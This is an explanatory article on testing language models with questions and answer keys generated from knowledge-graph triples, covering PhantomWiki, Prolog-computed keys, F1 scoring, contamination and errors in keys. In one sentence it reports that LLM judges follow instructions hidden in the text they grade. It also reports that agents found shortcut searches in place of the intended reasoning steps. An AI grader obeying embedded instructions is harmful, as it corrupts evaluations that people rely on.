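# Testing language models with text generated from knowledge-graph facts by templates

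## What is a templated test built from structured facts?

A templated test is an exam for a language model (a program trained on a large body of text to predict and write text) in which both the questions and the answers come from a list of facts. A computer program inserts the facts into fixed sentence patterns and works out the right answer to each question from the same list. In many other tests, a person writes each question, and then a person or another language model decides which answers count as right. Starting from the facts takes little work, and the evaluator has an answer to every question before testing any model. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, an early and widely used example that turns database entries into fill-in-the-blank sentences about, for instance, Dante's birthplace.

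### From facts to questions

The smallest unit is the triple, which is one fact written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lise Brell, job, baker). The order matters because swapping the subject and object of a relation like "mother of" makes the fact false. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, maintains a standard format for triples. An example in W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) shows why triples are more useful than a list of sentences. In the example, Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa, and Leonardo da Vinci created the Mona Lisa. Because the painting occurs in both facts, a program can use it to get from Bob to Leonardo.

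A knowledge graph is a collection of triples, with entities as nodes and relations as links between them. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, call this a "knowledge base" and define it by a set of entities *E* and a set of relation types *R*. Every triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) takes its subject and object from *E* and its relation from *R*. Wikidata is a large public knowledge graph that volunteers edit much as they edit Wikipedia. According to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*, it has over 120 million items, which corresponded to about 16 billion triples in 2025.

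A graph need not describe anything real. Here is a complete invented world, a set of triples about people who do not exist:

- (Ada Brell, mother of, Oren Brell)
- (Ada Brell, mother of, Lise Brell)
- (Oren Brell, friend of, Pim Tarro)
- (Oren Brell, job, surveyor)
- (Lise Brell, job, baker)
- (Pim Tarro, job, baker)

The program turns these triples into text using templates. A template is a fixed sentence or question with slots that the program fills from a triple. The template "The job of [subject] is [object]." and the triple about Lise give "The job of Lise Brell is baker." The template "[subject] is the mother of [object]." gives "Ada Brell is the mother of Oren Brell." Turning triples into text is called rendering. A language model can also do it, usually without awkward wording like "is baker".

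Questions have templates too, and the four below cover the most common types. The answer key, the set of answers that count as correct, comes directly from the triples.

| Question | Triples needed | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| What is the job of Oren Brell? | (Oren Brell, job, surveyor) | surveyor |
| What is the job of the friend of Oren Brell? | (Oren Brell, friend of, Pim Tarro), (Pim Tarro, job, baker) | baker |
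| Who is the person whose job is baker? | (Lise Brell, job, baker), (Pim Tarro, job, baker) | Lise Brell, Pim Tarro |
| How many children does Ada Brell have? | (Ada Brell, mother of, Oren Brell), (Ada Brell, mother of, Lise Brell) | 2 |

A question about Oren's own job takes a single lookup, but a question about his friend's job is multi-hop, meaning that the answer requires combining two or more triples. The program first finds that Oren's friend is Pim, then that Pim is a baker. It also needs a rule that friendship runs both ways, because the triple only records Oren as a friend of Pim. Oren's sister is also a baker, so a model that confused her with his friend would still get full marks.

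The question about bakers has two correct answers, and the evaluator must decide what half an answer is worth. A common choice is the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the right answers that the model found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025), a generator of invented worlds, grades lists of answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a world has four people, and the correct answers to a question are Lise and one other person. A model that names only Lise has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so it scores 0.67. A model that names all four people has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it also scores 0.67.

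Counting Ada's children requires a complete list of facts, which the other three questions mostly don't need. The answer is 2 because the example's world contains only the facts in the six triples. If a real knowledge graph were missing one of a woman's children, the computed count would be wrong and nothing in the graph would reveal the error.

### Why evaluators want a computed answer

Free-form answers are hard to mark. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had two models answer questions from three well-known question sets and asked human annotators which answers were correct. Exact comparison with the published reference answers rejected 48 (42%) of the 115 answers that the annotators accepted. Some of these answers were paraphrases; in other cases the reference list was incomplete or partly wrong. A looser rule, which accepted any answer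 that contained a reference answer, reduced the wrongful rejections to 19 but accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers.

Many evaluators therefore use a second language model, known as an LLM judge, to grade the answers. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, reports that such judges drift between runs, favour long answers and follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. The drift can be small; Feng and colleagues measured average differences of about 0.02 between two runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Incomplete references affected scores more in their study. On 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked wrong but the annotators judged right, judges given only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges also given retrieved facts averaged between 0.65 and 0.78. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found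 that even advanced models made noisy decisions when the criteria were detailed, and that taking a majority vote among several judgments helped less with each added vote.

Answer keys made by people or earlier pipelines also contain mistakes. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that benchmark builders rarely revisit their labels after release and that later benchmarks copy the labels, errors included. Land searched for items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones, a sign that the key may be wrong. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest.

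A computed key avoids much of this. A person who writes the key to the bakers question by hand might remember Lise and forget Pim, and every model that answered "Pim Tarro" would then lose a mark. A program that goes through all the job triples finds both. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) also computes its key, by running a query on the knowledge graph and taking the result as the complete set of correct answers. A computed key can still be wrong, though. Land traced some of the bad labels to mechanical labelling rules, and a program with a faulty rule will repeat its error on every question the rule applies to.

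Grading involves knowing the right answer and recognising it in the model's output. Templates mainly help with the first. An LLM judge may do the second well enough when answers are short. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, a judge model and a fixed rule agreed on 99.31% of runs where the answer was a whole number and the rule could find one in the model's output. But the rule found a final answer in only 74% of the runs. So even with a computed answer key, the evaluator still has to get models to state their answers in a form that a program can read, such as a single word or a comma-separated list.

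### With documents or without them

There are two ways to give such a test, and they measure different things.

In a closed-book test the model gets the question and no documents. The facts have to be real, and the score measures stored knowledge, meaning what the model can recall from its training (papers call it parametric knowledge). The Brell questions would be useless here, since no training text mentions the family and a model could only guess. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, tried exactly this comparison. They took facts from Wikidata and made two matching worlds, one with the real names and one with invented names, so that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. Without documents, models scored an F1 of about 20 out of 100 on multi-hop questions about the real names and close to zero on the same questions about the invented ones. (The F1 here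 is a relative of the one above that counts overlapping words.)

In a document-supplied test, the model also gets the rendered text or a tool to search it, so the score measures reading, search and reasoning. Suppose each person in the Brell world has a page. To find the job of Oren's friend, a model must open Oren's page, read that his friend is Pim, open Pim's page and read that Pim is a baker. If there are only four pages, they all fit into the prompt and the model doesn't need to search. With a hundred thousand pages, the model may reason perfectly and still fail because it never found Pim's page. To learn which ability caused a failure, an evaluator has to vary the demands on each one separately, for instance by adding pages while keeping the questions equally hard.

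The two kinds of score can differ widely, as Google's FACTS suite shows. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the suite, which has separate tests for recall, search and staying faithful to a supplied document. Its questions do not come from templates, and judge models grade the answers, but it makes the same separation. Among the models of late 2025, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on recall and 73.2% with a search tool, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The questions differ from test to test, so the gap between one model's scores is not a clean measurement. The order of the models is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 13 points on recall but trailed it by 5 on supplied documents.

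When the supplied documents are about real people, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the documents. A model that correctly reports Dante's birthplace may have read it on the page or already known it. This is the main reason for inventing the Brells.

### Three kinds of contamination

Test material in a model's training data can inflate its score. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) defines contamination as unintended overlap between training and test data, but notes that the field has no agreed definition and that some researchers count even reworded or translated questions. The overlap is hard to avoid for any fixed test because its makers publish it online for the sake of openness and, according to *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), model developers gather as much of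 the internet as they can. Outsiders can seldom check what the training data contains.

For templated tests a finer division is useful.

Wording contamination means that the model has seen the test sentences themselves. If "The job of Lise Brell is baker." was on a public page before training, the model may remember it. When researchers hid one of the answer options in questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 reproduced it word for word 57% of the time. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites this 2024 result as a sign of substantial memorisation.

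Fact contamination means that the model has learned the tested facts from other text, whatever the wording of the test. For example, a template can produce a new sentence about Dante's birthplace, but the model may already know where he was born. This is not a problem in a closed-book test, which is meant to measure stored facts, but it spoils a test of reading because the model can answer from memory. Studies reviewed in *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) indicate that recent publication alone does not make a test set clean.

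Generator contamination means that the model has trained on other output from the program that makes the test. For example, a model might train on descriptions of a million other invented families, written with the same templates but never mentioning the Brells. It would have seen neither the test sentences nor the test facts, but it would have had a lot of practice at finding jobs in sentences that begin "The job of", and at the two steps that "the job of the friend of" always requires. This is a realistic concern because a program that can mark a test can also reward a model during training. *Evolve on Graph* uses its questions with computed answers this way.

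### What templates may cost

Templates can produce unnatural sentences, such as "The job of Pim Tarro is baker." Gu and colleagues call templates of this sort "overly simplistic" and doubt that they can probe reasoning in realistic settings. A model's score on stilted text may not carry over to the text that people write, and a model may fail on an odd phrasing of a fact that it would get right in ordinary wording.

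Templates also reduce variety. A program can render a million job triples in an afternoon, but with one template per relation they all have the same shape, and a model that can handle one can probably handle most of the others. The number of questions is then a poor measure of how much the test covers.

The last possible drawback of templates is weaker protection from training data, even though that protection is often the reason for using them. An evaluator can easily generate new names and facts for every test and keep them private until the test is run, but the templates stay the same. Once the program that generates the tests is public, anyone can produce unlimited practice material, by accident or on purpose, and only the contents of the slots remain unknown.

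## How are a whole test and its answers generated?

PhantomWiki, Gong and colleagues' generator of invented worlds, creates the people, the articles about them, the questions and the answers without using a language model. The user chooses a few settings, such as the number of people, and a seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. Changing only the seed produces an entirely different world.

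### Making the people and the articles

The program generates the families first. It picks a person, gives that person a parent or a child, and repeats this until the world has the number of people the user set. The user can also set the number of family trees, their depth and the maximum number of children. The program gives each person a first name that fits their gender and a surname that fits their place in the tree, from a pool that allows 15 million full names.

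Friendships come next and are random, with every pair of people having the same probability of being friends (an Erdős–Rényi graph). For people to have *k* friends on average in a world of *n* people, that probability must be *k*/(*n* − 1). For example, an average of four friends among 500 people requires a probability of 4/499, or about 0.8%.

Finally, the program gives each person a date of birth that agrees with the family tree, a job from a list of over 300 and a hobby from a list of over 600. The dates can be implausible for friends. In the small sample world that Gong and colleagues use for their worked examples, Dino Beltran was born in 958 and his only friend, Alvaro Smock, in 867. This doesn't affect the answer key, because the facts only have to be consistent with each other, not plausible.

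To render the facts as text, the program uses a fixed sentence for each relation and puts all the sentences about one person into one article, under the headings "Family", "Friends" and "Attributes". In this style, Oren Brell's article would read roughly like this:

> The mother of Oren Brell is Ada Brell. The sibling of Oren Brell is Lise Brell. The friend of Oren Brell is Pim Tarro. The job of Oren Brell is surveyor.

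A real PhantomWiki article is a little longer, averaging about 160 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Part of the length is repetition. For example, Dino's article lists Orlando both as his sibling and as his brother. Gong and colleagues also tried having a language model write the articles, but stopped when they found factual errors.

### Building the question and its query together

PhantomWiki doesn't store a list of question templates. It produces them from a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with words or with other symbols until only words and slots remain. With its symbols renamed, the grammar is short enough to give whole:

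```
QUESTION -> Who is PERSON?
          | What is the [attribute] of PERSON?
          | How many [relations] does SOMEONE have?
PERSON   -> the [relation] of SOMEONE
          | the person whose [attribute] is [value]
SOMEONE  -> PERSON
          | [name]
```

The vertical bar means "or". PERSON can contain SOMEONE, and SOMEONE can turn back into PERSON, so a question can keep growing, from "the friend of David" to "the brother of the friend of David" and so on. A depth limit stops this. Gong and colleagues set the limit at 20 in their experiments, which yields 50 templates. The longest are questions about someone eight relations away from the starting point. Raising the limit adds longer chains but no new kinds of question, so the number of templates grows only in proportion to the depth.

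The grammar also excludes questions that ask directly for an attribute of a named person, because an attribute question has to go through PERSON, and PERSON can't be a plain name. PhantomWiki can therefore generate a question about the job of Oren's friend but not one that asks directly for Oren's job.

The answers come from Prolog, a programming language for logic. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules. Given a query, Prolog searches for every combination of values that makes the query true. Gong and colleagues attached a piece of a Prolog query to the grammar's rules, so that each time the question gains a phrase, the query gains a condition. Here is how that works for a question with two relations:

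| Rule applied | Question so far | Query so far |
|---|---|---|
| QUESTION → Who is PERSON? | Who is PERSON? | find every Y |
| PERSON → the [relation] of SOMEONE | Who is the [relation A] of SOMEONE? | A(X1, Y) |
| SOMEONE → PERSON → the [relation] of SOMEONE | Who is the [relation A] of the [relation B] of SOMEONE? | A(X1, Y), B(X2, X1) |
| SOMEONE → [name] | Who is the [relation A] of the [relation B] of [name]? | A(X1, Y), B([name], X1) |

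A condition like A(X1, Y) means that Y is the A of X1, and the commas mean "and". The program then fills the slots in the question and in the query with the same values. If it picks "sibling", "friend" and "Pim Tarro", the question is "Who is the sibling of the friend of Pim Tarro?" and the query is:

```
sibling(X1, Y), friend("Pim Tarro", X1)
```

The Brell world contains no triple about siblings. It has only the two triples about Ada's children, and the friendship triple runs from Oren to Pim, while the question starts from Pim. Prolog needs three rules to bridge these gaps:

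```
sibling(X, Y) :- mother_of(M, X), mother_of(M, Y), X \= Y.
friend(X, Y)  :- friend_of(X, Y).
friend(X, Y)  :- friend_of(Y, X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and `X \= Y` means that X and Y are different. Under the first rule, two different people are siblings if they have the same mother, M. The other two rules make friendship mutual.

Prolog starts with the first condition of the query, `sibling(X1, Y)`. Ada is the mother of both Oren and Lise, so the condition holds when X1 is Oren and Y is Lise, and also when X1 is Lise and Y is Oren. Prolog then checks the second condition in each case. Pim is a friend of Oren by the reversed friendship rule, but no triple connects Pim to Lise. Only the first case meets both conditions, so the answer key is Lise Brell.

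Omitting one condition from a rule can make many answers wrong. If the sibling rule didn't require X and Y to differ, Oren would count as his own sibling and the answer key would wrongly include him. The key to every other question about siblings would have the same kind of error.

PhantomWiki's articles state who someone's siblings are, so it uses rules only for more distant relatives. For example, Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and Y is a son of A. The same few rules work for a world of any size. Prolog treats anything it can't derive as false, which is correct in this case because the program made the whole world. Someone at the top of a family tree has no recorded mother and, in this world, really has none.

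The model being tested is given only the articles and the questions, not the Prolog facts or the queries. The evaluator gets the complete list of answers, but not a list of the facts behind each answer. When Pan and Yu (2026) used PhantomWiki in *Training a Knowledge Base* to study how an agent can organise a store of documents, they could measure whether the agent was right but could not use diagnostics that depend on knowing which documents it needed. Other generators record the supporting facts. SynthKGQA, introduced in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, makes questions from any existing knowledge graph and stores the supporting triples with each one, so an evaluator can grade the search as well as the answer.

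New kinds of question are fairly easy to add because the question and the query come from the same rules. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds by extending both the grammar and the queries. One compares the people at the ends of two chains, for example by asking which of them is older. The other puts up to three conditions on people along the chain, for example by asking about a friend whose hobby is reading.

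PhantomWiki borrows from several older rule-based generators. bAbI, by Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), consists of 20 sets of questions about very short stories from a simulated world, in which people walk between rooms and pick things up. Each set exercises one skill, such as combining two facts or counting, so a low score points to a particular weakness. CLUTRR, by Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), turns family graphs into short stories and asks how two of the characters are related when the story doesn't say, so the model has to derive the relation. Researchers can train a model on short chains of relations and test it on longer ones. *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, by Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2020), introduced Compositional Freebase Questions, in which rules generate each question together with a formal query over Freebase, then a large public knowledge graph,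 much as PhantomWiki pairs each question with a Prolog query. Its main contribution was a way to split the questions so that the test set combines familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways. PhantomWiki mainly adds a library of articles to search. In CLUTRR, as Gong and colleagues point out, one story holds everything a question needs, while in PhantomWiki the model has to find the right articles among thousands.

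### Scoring a list of answers

Many PhantomWiki questions have several correct answers, and the instructions require the model to list them all, separated by commas. The F1 score is then calculated by comparing whole names.

On the question about bakers, whose correct answers are Lise and Pim, "Lise" alone scores 2/3. Adding a wrong name, as in "Lise, Oren", halves the precision and lowers the score to 1/2. "Lise, Pim, Oren" scores 4/5 because the recall is perfect and the precision is 2/3.

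Suppose there are two bakers, a model has correctly named Lise, and its candidate for the other is right with probability *p*. Leaving the candidate out gives an F1 of 2/3. Adding the candidate gives 1 if the guess is right and 1/2 if it is wrong, or 1/2 + *p*/2 on average, so guessing raises the average score if *p* is above 1/3. F1 therefore gives some reward for good guesses, which a strict rule of "all names or nothing" would not.

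When a question has one answer and the reply gives one name, F1 is 0 or 1, the same as exact matching. A world's score is the plain average over its questions, and Gong and colleagues then average over worlds made with different seeds.

### Setting the difficulty

An evaluator can make a PhantomWiki test harder by asking for more reasoning steps or by adding people.

The number of steps depends on the length of the chain and on the relations in it. "Friend" takes one step, because the friend's name is in the article. "Nephew" takes two, because the model has to find a sibling and then the sibling's son. "Second cousin" takes five. Two questions from the same template can therefore differ a lot in difficulty, depending on which relation the program puts in the slot.

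In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) kept only immediate family and friend relations and dropped the "How many" questions, so that a question of difficulty *d* requires exactly *d* articles. They generated 330 questions from each world of 25 people, with difficulties from 1 to 9.

Even a clean difficulty scale counts only the steps in the intended solution, and a model may find a shorter one. In the *PhantomEnvironments* experiments, questions with extra conditions seemed harder, but agents learned to find the right article with a single search for a rare attribute instead of following the intended steps.

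Adding people makes the relevant articles harder to find. Once a world has about 1,000 people, its articles no longer fit into the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4o, for example, can read at once, and the model needs a way to search. Generating large worlds is cheap. These are the total times that Gong and colleagues report, using eight cores of an ordinary server processor for the 100,000-person world:

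| People | Time to generate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 second |
| 1,000 | 3 seconds |
| 10,000 | 21 seconds |
| 100,000 | 5.6 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 hours |

The question stage accounts for most of the last figure. It took 3.5 hours, while writing a million articles took under 12 minutes. The question stage was over 50 times slower for a million people than for 100,000, probably because every query has to search a much larger set of facts. A million people is about half the number of biographies on Wikipedia, so speed isn't a practical limit. The number of possible worlds isn't a limit either, because it is astronomically large.

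The two settings are meant to separate reasoning from retrieval, but they don't do so completely. Half of the 50 templates start from a description such as "the person whose job is baker" instead of a name. With a little over 300 jobs, a world of 50 people rarely has two bakers, while a world of 5,000 has about 16 people in each job. The question is worded the same in both worlds, but in the larger one the model has to follow about 16 chains and list all the people at the ends of them. A drop in score between small and large worlds therefore reflects both harder searching and longer answers. Gong and colleagues partly control for this by plotting scores by number of steps for questions with a single answer, though only in the worlds of 50 people.

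### What models scored in 2025

In the main experiment, Gong and colleagues generated worlds of 50, 500 and 5,000 people, with three seeds for each size. For each world, they filled each of the 50 templates ten times to make 500 questions. They tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller version of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

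Each model took the test in several ways. In the simplest, its prompt contained every article in the generated world, followed by the question. A second version added worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. A third gave the model only the four articles whose text was most similar to the question, which is the basic form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the last, called ReAct, the model worked as an agent that could open an article by name or search for a word, reason about the result, and continue for up to 50 steps.

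The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for models that read every article, with worked examples, and for models that search as agents. At 5,000 people, the articles no longer fit in the context window, so models could not read them all.

| Model | Reading, 50 people | Reading, 500 | Searching, 50 | Searching, 500 | Searching, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
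| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.4 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 30.9 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 34.6 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 52.4 | 19.7 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

Reading worked best in the smallest worlds and got worse as the text grew, even though the text still fit into the prompt. Llama lost almost half its score as the world grew from 50 to 500 people. Searching scored lower in the smallest worlds, but its scores barely fell as the worlds grew. GPT-4o's score fell by less than two points while the world grew a hundredfold. These GPT-4o scores don't cover all three seeds because of the cost, so differences of a point or two between them mean little. The general pattern is more reliable because Llama's scores, which cover all three seeds, show it too.

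DeepSeek-R1-32B was an exception because it was as good as any model at reading 50 articles but nearly useless as an agent. Gong and colleagues attribute this to weak tool-calling, meaning that the model was bad at issuing searches in the required way. If so, its agent score of 5.5 does not measure reasoning.

RAG did badly everywhere. No model scored above 21 with it in a world of 50 people, or above 11 in a world of 5,000. To answer "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?", a model has to read David's article to learn the friend's name, then find the friend's article. A search for text similar to the question will probably find David's article, but it is unlikely to find the friend's, because the friend's name isn't in the question. Basic RAG searches only once, before the model has read anything, so the model can't look up the friend afterwards. RAG could answer one-step questions,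 but its scores were close to zero from five steps on. Models that had the full text of a small world didn't fall that low until about 15 steps.

Both reading and searching were close to perfect on the easiest questions, so an overall score of 50 means that a model can follow short chains of relations but fails on long ones. More than half of the 50 templates chain at least four relations because the depth limit is 20. The same model would have scored higher with a lower limit, so a PhantomWiki score can only be interpreted together with the settings that produced the questions.

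### Newer models and other agents

All four models are now old, and later studies have used PhantomWiki with newer ones, though usually for some other purpose than ranking models.

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) compared agent designs on one world of 500 people and tested Llama-3.3-70B again. Its ReAct agent used the same ten worked examples as the original experiment but scored 24.4, where Gong and colleagues had measured 35.6. The software around the model and the number of worlds were different, but 11 points is a large gap for what is nominally the same method. With the same model, an agent that wrote code to call its tools scored 38.1. DOLORES, the paper's own design, breaks a question into small subtasks and gives each to a separate call of the model, and it scored 51.2. With Qwen3-32B, a newer but smaller model, scores ranged from 16.0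 to 36.9 depending on the agent.

Part of DOLORES's advantage came from examples that its designers wrote for each test to show how to break down similar questions. Without them, Qwen3-32B's score on PhantomWiki fell from 36.9 to 11.3. The size of the drop is unsurprising, because all the questions come from a small grammar and a few good examples can cover nearly every form a question may take. An evaluator who compares models on a templated test needs to give them all the same examples, and even then the result partly measures how well each model copies a pattern.

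Pan and Yu tested gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, on a PhantomWiki world of 405 people. Before they reorganised the document store, the model scored between 0.73 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, with at most 15 actions per question. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 table, because the questions came from only eight templates with one to five steps and Pan and Yu had split the articles into single sentences. Some of the apparently large improvement is probably real.

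Their own generator, KBGym, shows more clearly where the difficulty now lies. It follows the style of PhantomWiki, with 500 people and ten classes of question. On chains of one to three relations from a named person, gpt-5-mini was perfect at every world size they tried. It did much worse on questions that require a complete set, such as counting the people who share a property or finding someone from a combination of attributes with no name to start from. This is partly because a search returned five sentences at a time, so finding all 29 residents of one city took six of the 15 actions. Overall scores fell from 0.83 to 0.67 as the world grew from 120 to 500 people. For a model that can follow a chain reliably, lengthening the answer list may be a better way to make a test hard than lengthening the chain.

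Later work also supports the finding that searching still works well in large worlds. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues trained small models as search agents in one invented world and tested them in new ones, where they did only slightly worse with 10,000 people than with 1,000. In *GraphWalk*, Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026) report a similar result from a different kind of world. They gave models either a whole graph in the prompt or a few simple tools for moving around it, and the tools helped more as the graph grew.

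PhantomWiki invents its people but not its relations, so a model still needs to know from training what a nephew is. GraphWalk's main test also removes this dependence by giving nodes, properties and relations random, meaningless labels. Its 12 question templates include counts, paths of varying length and combinations of logical conditions. A test like this comes closer to measuring reasoning over structure alone, but it looks even less like anything a person would ask.

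None of these studies ran the strongest models of 2026 on PhantomWiki. The closest evidence comes from *GraphNIAH* (2026), which puts questions about real-world graphs into long prompts and tests models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 families. These models got many of the questions wrong, but they ran at low reasoning effort, so the scores probably understate what they can do.

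## When is the computed answer wrong?

If the program that computes an answer key has no bugs, the key is guaranteed to be correct, but only relative to the triples and rules it was computed from. If *T* is the set of triples, *R* the set of rules and *q* the query behind a question, the key contains every answer *y* for which *q*(*y*) follows from *T* and *R*, and no others.

In a test built on a real knowledge graph, triples may be false or missing, the question may not mean the same thing as the query, and the grader may fail to recognise a right answer. In an invented world, the triples are true and complete by definition, so only the wording and the grading can go wrong.

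### Missing triples

PhantomWiki makes the closed-world assumption, under which any fact the program can't derive is false. Under the open-world assumption, such a fact is unknown. Both assumptions give the same answers while the triples are complete. But if someone deletes (Pim Tarro, job, baker) from the Brell world while Pim still works as a baker, the closed-world assumption wrongly makes it false that Pim is a baker, while the open-world assumption leaves it unknown.

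| Question | Key under the closed-world assumption | True answer | What the remaining triples support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the job of Oren Brell? | surveyor | surveyor | surveyor, perhaps another job too |
| What is the job of the friend of Oren Brell? | none | baker | unknown |
| Who is the person whose job is baker? | Lise Brell | Lise Brell, Pim Tarro | Lise Brell, perhaps others |
| How many people are bakers? | 1 | 2 | at least 1 |
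| Is Pim Tarro a baker? | no | yes | unknown |

The effect of a missing triple depends on the form of the query. A query that only joins facts with "and" can lose answers, but the answers it still returns are right. A query that counts, negates or looks for the oldest person can return a wrong answer. The empty key does the least harm, because the program can detect it and drop the question. Nothing flags the errors in the last three rows. On the question about bakers, a model that correctly named both people would get an F1 of 2/3, while a model that named only Lise would get an F1 of 1.

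Real graphs always lack some facts, yet test generators often query them as if they were complete. HalluHunter, the generator in *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024), makes closed-book questions from Wikidata. To avoid open questions with several correct answers, it uses only triples whose subject has a single value for the relation, so it can ask for the capital of China but not for "the city of China". But it counts only the values listed in Wikidata. If Wikidata lists only one of a person's two children, the question passes the check, and a model that names the other child is marked wrong.

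False options in multiple-choice questions carry the same risk. HalluHunter takes them from other triples with the same relation, so "Who is a child of Donald Trump?" gets children of Barack Obama, Bill Clinton and Bill Gates as false options. This is safe for parents, because people have few of them, but less safe for schools or jobs, which many people share. In the damaged Brell world, a question with Lise as the right answer could offer Pim as a false option.

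*Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generates false statements by randomly replacing an entity or a relation in a true triple, without checking that the result is false. A random choice among almost five million entities will seldom produce a true statement, but it will often produce an absurd one that any model can reject. Replacing the relation is more likely to produce a true statement. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" may become "Barack Obama lived in Hawaii", which is also true. Plausible statements make a better test, but they are also more likely to be true.

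### False, outdated and disputed facts

Some wrong answers come from errors in the graph. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) traced one faulty question to a Wikidata triple that lists "flow measurement", which is a task, as a product of the company Sage Metering. Other triples are out of date. The answer key for "Who is the president of Peru now?" still lists Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016.

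An evaluator can avoid this by storing dates with the facts. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) generates a fictional user's life as a list of facts, each with the period during which it holds. Questions can then refer to a particular date, and the program can compute that the user was a baker in March and a surveyor in June. Liu and colleagues avoided some of the problem more crudely, by deleting the entities in their graph that represented time-limited facts, such as one person's term in office.

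Sources can also disagree about a fact that never changes. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) includes a question about Mother Teresa's date of birth, and its answer key accepts both 26 and 27 August 1910. A test built from a graph with only one of these dates would mark the other wrong.

A true answer can still be the wrong one to grade against if the evidence documents don't contain it. InfoSeek, a set of questions about images, takes its answers from Wikidata but uses Wikipedia articles as evidence. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of the Wright Brothers National Memorial. The answer key lists its elevation as "10 foot", but the article doesn't give the elevation, so a model that relies only on the article can't produce the expected answer.

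### Questions that don't match their queries

Every entity in a graph has its own identifier, but a template prints only its name. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could be about several athletes, a character in *The Great Gatsby* or a neighbour in a comic strip. The query that computes the answer picks one of them, and the reader can't tell which. An evaluator can avoid this in an invented world by never using a name twice, but has to add identifying information to questions about real people. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026) repaired a set of questions about scholarly publications by inserting web identifiers into 266 of them, which made those questions precise but unnatural.

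A template can also state the wrong relation. StepGame tests spatial reasoning by describing the relative positions of objects, one sentence per relation, and asking how two of them are placed. The sentences come from 214 templates written by crowdworkers. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) found in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* that 14 of these templates were wrong. For example, one template for "A is to the right of B" put B on the right of A. The answer key follows the intended relation, so a model that reads such a sentence correctly can be marked wrong.

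Fourteen bad templates out of 214 is 6.5%, but the share of bad stories is much larger when the stories are long. Of the stories with one sentence, 7.64% contained a faulty one. If each sentence is faulty with probability *p*, independently of the others, a story of *k* sentences contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.0764 and *k* = 10, this gives 54.8%, and Li and colleagues counted 54.29%. On this test, a model's score would fall with the number of steps even if its reasoning didn't get worse. Earlier studies had used the faulty version to evaluate models. After the repair, a system in which GPT-3 translated the sentences and a logic program did the reasoning made 2 errors in 1,000 examples.

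Li and colleagues could not repair every template. Crowdworkers had written the same sentence for three different relations, so readers of a finished story could not tell which relation the answer key was based on. The easiest protection is to check the templates before using them. Liu and colleagues had people review a template for each of their 633 relations, which was feasible, while reviewing 16.9 million triples would not have been. Automatic wording rules can also work well. Annotators judged that 98.5% of the questions HalluHunter generated by rule kept the triple's meaning, despite some bad grammar.

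A subtler mismatch occurs when a question's wording is narrower than the relation in the graph. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) reports that PathQuestion, a set of questions about chains of relations, sometimes uses "daughter" or "husband" where the graph has only "children" or "spouse". If a question asks for the daughter of someone who also has a son, the query would return both children. The paper's audit used a language model to flag these cases, so it shows that they exist but does not give a reliable rate.

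### How often published question sets are wrong

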